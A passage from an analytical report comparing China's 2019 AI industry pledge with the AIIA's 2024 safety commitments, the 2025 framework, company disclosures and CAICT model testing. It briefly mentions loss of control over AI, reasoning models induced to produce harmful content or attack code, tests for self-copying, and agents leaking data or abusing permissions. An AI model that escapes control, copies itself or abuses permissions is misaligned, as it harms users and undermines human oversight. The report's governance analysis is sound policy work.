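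Public pressure seems to have had clearer effects than the pledge. In a 2019 survey that MERICS cites, more than 70 percent of respondents worried about privacy violations from face recognition. That year a visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for introducing face recognition at its entrance, and won. According to MERICS, consumer anger helped push regulators towards stricter rules on personal data. If a company collected less face data in 2021 than in 2019, a lawsuit or new law would be at least as plausible a reason as the pledge.

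Looking for direct changes in companies arguably misses how such texts work. Shen and Liu explain in *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI* that soft law, meaning rules without mandatory force, takes effect when organisations adopt it themselves, write it into contracts or face public and commercial pressure to follow it. Technical standards can also become binding indirectly when a law refers to them. On this view, the pledge could matter by giving engineers, customers and testers a shared vocabulary. For example, a property manager who wants a "controllable" gate could ask for a robustness test and a shutdown button, and the supplier would understand the request.

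CAICT's framework gives this argument some support, since it cites the pledge and led to tests that recognisably correspond to Articles 5 to 9. It is harder to show that the wider industry took its vocabulary from the pledge. Shen and Liu do not mention the pledge among their examples of industry initiatives, which are the Beijing principles and a July 2021 initiative on trustworthy AI that more than 20 universities and companies joined.

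People close to the process have openly acknowledged a gap between principles and practice. In slides for CAICT, Wang describes "empty talk" about trustworthy AI as insufficient and repeats the criticism that companies use ethics for "moral whitewashing". In April 2026, *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), an article in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, still listed incomplete standards and a shortage of professional tools among the problems in companies' ethics governance. Article 11 had asked signatories to work on both almost seven years earlier.

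None of these papers measured the pledge's own effect on companies. That would require comparing signatories with similar non-signatories, before and after 2019, on something observable, such as whether they reviewed projects or tested for bias. Without a public list of signatories, an outside researcher cannot form the two groups.

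## The alliance's later safety commitments compared with the pledge

More than five years after the draft pledge, the AIIA issued the AI Safety Commitments, a new set of voluntary promises, and published the names of the companies that made them. Seventeen companies signed on 24 December 2024, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the social enterprise Concordia AI. CAICT says in its 2026 safety report that it drafted the commitments, so their authorship is clearer than the pledge's.

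Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent signed the commitments, as did four younger developers of large language models: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The other signatories listed in AGORA's English copy are Ant Group, iFlytek, SenseTime, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, China Mobile, an AI subsidiary of China Telecom, and Megvii, whose governance committee MERICS had found hard to assess. Fewer than 2 percent of the alliance's members signed, but Concordia AI counts most of China's leading AI developers among the signatories.

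### What the companies promised

Under the first commitment, each company appoints a leader for AI safety and sets up a specialised team. The company also sets "realistic safety risk baselines", which are limits it chooses on how much risk it will accept, and takes suitable precautions when it releases a model as open source. Those precautions matter because a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it.

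In the second commitment, companies promise to red-team their models (have experts attack them to find out how they fail) before releasing or updating them, and to test large models in fields such as health care, finance and law. The third and fourth commitments cover data and infrastructure. Companies should encrypt business data, watch for "data poisoning" (false or harmful examples planted in the training data), try to break into their own systems, and decide in advance who handles an incident.

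The fifth commitment is to disclose safety measures and tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks. The last is to research the risks of newer applications, such as robots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user), and to share the findings.

| | Draft pledge, May 2019 | AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Named signatories | No public list | Seventeen companies |
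| Required organisation | Ethics reviews, with no particular body to do them | A leader for AI safety and a specialised team |
| Testing before release | Risk evaluation, at no particular time | Red-teaming before each release or update |
| Disclosure | Transparency, with no particular audience | Safety measures, and each model's abilities, limits and risks |
| Loss of control | People must be able to supervise a system and take over promptly | Research on "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots |
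| Penalties | None | None |

The later commitments improve on the pledge mainly by specifying who does what and when. A journalist can ask Huawei who leads its AI safety work, or ask Baidu whether it red-teamed a model before the latest update, and a company without an answer has probably broken its promise. Nobody could ask the pledge's signatories such questions, because they were not named.

The 2024 commitments are weaker, though, on human control and discrimination. The draft pledge required signatories to make sure that people could take over from a system, while the commitments treat uncontrollable behaviour only as a research topic. Article 9 of the pledge called for continual testing for discrimination, which the commitments list only as something to study in frontier applications. The commitments also omit ethics reviews, although state rules already required them for some research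 by 2024.

The company behind the invented face-recognition gate would now have to attack its own model before each update, perhaps with photographs and masks. It would also have to publish the model's limitations. If it knew that the gate wrongly refused people over 70 four times as often as everyone else, it ought to disclose that, but no commitment clearly requires it to measure the difference.

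Companies do not have to publish red-teaming results, and the commitments set no common level of acceptable risk. The companies accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", a phrase as vague as "society's supervision" in the draft pledge.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) quotes stronger promises from the 2024 text, including continuous testing throughout a model's life and "alignment checks". Neither promise is in AGORA's copy. The Chinese text of a 2025 revision, which keeps most of the original wording, matches AGORA's copy on this point, so the companies probably promised to red-team models before releases and updates but not continuously.

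### Pledge or Seoul?

The 2024 commitments do not mention the pledge. Both documents come from the same alliance and secretariat, and both refer to self-discipline and people-centred AI. These phrases are very common in Chinese policy, so they are weak evidence that the commitments were based on the pledge. Much of the commitments' content seems to have come from elsewhere.

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments obtained safety commitments from sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer of frontier models to sign at the summit. The AIIA later published its own commitments, and a month afterwards *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compared the two texts. Both contain promises on red-teaming, transparency and internal safety organisation,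 sometimes in identical words, and Singer concludes that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese text directly.

According to Singer, one reason for writing a separate document instead of signing the existing one is that ideas with Chinese roots have more legitimacy in China, so Chinese institutions often launch a domestic version of an international idea first. In 2023, for example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led statement on AI risks.

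The AIIA's text is more detailed than the Seoul commitments on data, infrastructure and open source. Its main weakness by comparison is on red lines. The Seoul signatories promised to define risks they would not accept and, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports, not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

If red-teamers find that a new model can guide a beginner through a serious cyberattack, and the developer cannot fix it, a company that signed at Seoul should hold the model back. A company that signed only the AIIA's commitments has done its testing and should tell the public about the risk, but it has not promised to cancel the launch. It could write such a rule into its own risk baseline, but it could also choose a weaker one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show its support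 for AI.

In Singer's account, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials created the pledge and made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. This is the strongest claim anyone has made for the influence of the alliance's early work. But Singer does not trace any particular rule to the pledge, so its contribution is hard to separate from that of the other recommendations.

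### The July 2025 framework

The next version came out on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, had called the conference an early test of how seriously China's leaders would take frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) hosted the session. CnAISDA is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that started in February as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

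Yu Xiaohui, president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA, presented the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another state think tank. According to CAICT's announcement, reposted by the Chinese security site Secrss, the framework adds international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks to the 2024 text.

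The cooperation clause is a new, seventh commitment. Under it, companies should share with other countries their experience of assessing and preventing risks, and support public education and skills training. Both themes were in Articles 9 and 13 of the draft pledge, but the 2024 commitments had largely dropped them. The framework's English and Chinese versions seem to be written for different readers here. In the Chinese version, self-discipline is a key to winning the trust of society (社会信任), while in the English version it is a foundation for "gaining the trust of the international community".

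On frontier risks, the revision covers people's misuse of AI better than the 2024 version did, but it no longer refers to AI that escapes its operators' control. In the sixth commitment, companies now promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk situations. Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to help build weapons. The revision removed the 2024 sentence on bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

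That omission looks worse since May 2026, when Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported from its own monitoring of frontier models that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

CAICT planned to implement the framework by having companies disclose what they do and by testing whether it works. Only disclosure has produced much that the public can see.

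### What the companies disclosed

According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked the signatories for details by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety tests. CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited documents by OpenAI and Anthropic as references.

In July 2025, 18 companies published 43 examples of their practices on a website for the commitments. CAICT reports that these cover team structures, risk-management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. By January 2026 the commitments had 22 signatories, so at least four had not taken part in July, though some of those may have signed later.

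Eighteen companies is a high turnout for a voluntary scheme, and the pledge never led to similar disclosures. But the disclosures look thin, because the 43 examples average about 2.4 per company and each company had made six commitments. Unless many examples covered several commitments, the average company gave no example for more than half of its commitments. Companies also chose what to publish and had little reason to include their failures.

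CAICT's report suggests that Chinese practice is strongest in security. Tencent built a tool that scans AI infrastructure for known weaknesses, and iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and tries to break into it. This work is valuable, but most of it is ordinary information security applied to AI. The report uses OpenAI, rather than a Chinese company, as its example of how to decide which frontier risks are acceptable.

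The report also acknowledges that AI safety in large companies usually belongs to one business department, which struggles to coordinate legal, technical and research staff elsewhere in the group. A company can therefore meet the wording of the first commitment with a team that has little power. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile all helped with the report, which makes this admission more credible but is a reason to doubt the praise for their practices.

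CAICT recommends testing to check whether the disclosures are true, but in January 2026 it still described such checks as a future step. It does already test models with the alliance. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, gives results from July 2025 for 15 models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu.

| CAICT's risk rating | Models |
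|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

The tests covered models that write code, and one concern was how often an amateur could get a complete attack program from them. All three developers had signed the commitments seven months earlier, yet 11 of the 15 models were rated medium or high risk. The ratings show that CAICT is willing to give its own signatories poor marks, but they do not prove a breach, since the commitments set no maximum risk.

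According to ChinAI, CAICT reports most of its results without naming the models. One unnamed Chinese reasoning model, for instance, produced harmful content 200 percent more often when testers tried to induce it. A hospital choosing a model would want to know which one that was. Companies still decide whether to enter the tests. For 2026, CAICT invited them to register for a new round in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results.

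### The dispute over follow-through

Observers disagree about how significant these commitments are. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a guest commentary on CnAISDA, acknowledges that the 2024 commitments closely resemble Seoul's but finds that little substantive action has followed. CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget. None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from what the commentary calls the second round of commitments in July 2025.

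A published reply calls the article highly misleading on this last point. According to the reply, the "second round" was only the AIIA's plan for future work, so companies had not signed it yet. It also says that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments.

The reply is right that DeepSeek's absence does not show that it had backed out, but "work plan" is a poor description of the July framework. The framework consists of seven promises in the same form as the six from 2024, while the plan for disclosure and testing was in CAICT's accompanying announcement. Companies also signed the framework, including five that Zhang and colleagues count as not having signed in 2024. Adding these to the original seventeen gives 22, the number CAICT reports for the 2024 commitments. CAICT most likely treats the two texts as one continuing scheme,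 in which DeepSeek was already a member and had no need to sign again.

What DeepSeek has published matters more than the dispute over its signature. Zhang and colleagues write that the company has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but did not release the evaluations. These are the tests outsiders would most want to see. The fifth commitment covers safety measures and a model's limits but does not clearly require the release of test results, so DeepSeek could comply without giving the public enough information to judge the danger.

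AI Frontiers calls compliance with the Seoul commitments patchy worldwide, not only in China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published fuller safety frameworks, but that these have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. The American companies also faced legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, so their better record on publishing is not due to voluntary promises alone.

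The sceptics' argument about frontier risks is stronger on balance, but the defenders are right that the scheme is active. CAICT followed up with the signatories within three months, most of them published something, and new companies joined. Nobody has shown that any company delayed or changed a model because of the commitments.

Some recent events are consistent with the commitments. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model. Both companies had signed the commitments in 2024, ByteDance through Volcano Engine, but they also had to consider regulators, customers and competitors.

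### Self-discipline in 2026

The alliance still promotes voluntary rules now that the state has binding ones for ethics review. At its plenary meeting on 3 February 2026, Yu Xiaohui named stronger industry self-discipline as one of five priorities for the year, according to SESEC. An MIIT official had called for the same thing in a speech there. The alliance had grown to 1,439 members by then. It also presented version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which CAICT says has a separate category for frontier risks.

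AI agents have since become a main concern. An agent that books travel or answers email needs access to accounts, messages and payment details, so its mistakes can do more damage than a chatbot's wrong answer. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes how the agent OpenClaw made the subject a national issue in China, and how CAICT and university researchers disclosed and patched a vulnerability in it. SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* reports that at the alliance's next plenary, in April, Yu warned that agents could leak private data and abuse their permissions, and said that safety governance had to advance together with deployment.

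In July 2026 a different body, the China Internet Association, released a self-regulatory pact on how AI agents collect, process and use personal information. According to TechNode, the first signatories included Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other internet companies. The four named companies had also signed the AIIA's commitments in 2024.

The association is almost certainly the Internet Society of China under another English name, which wrote the internet industry's pledge in 2002. Its new pact covers a narrower subject than the AI pledge or the 2024 commitments, so it should be easier to tell whether a company has complied. It is unclear whether the association has again given members a way to report one another.
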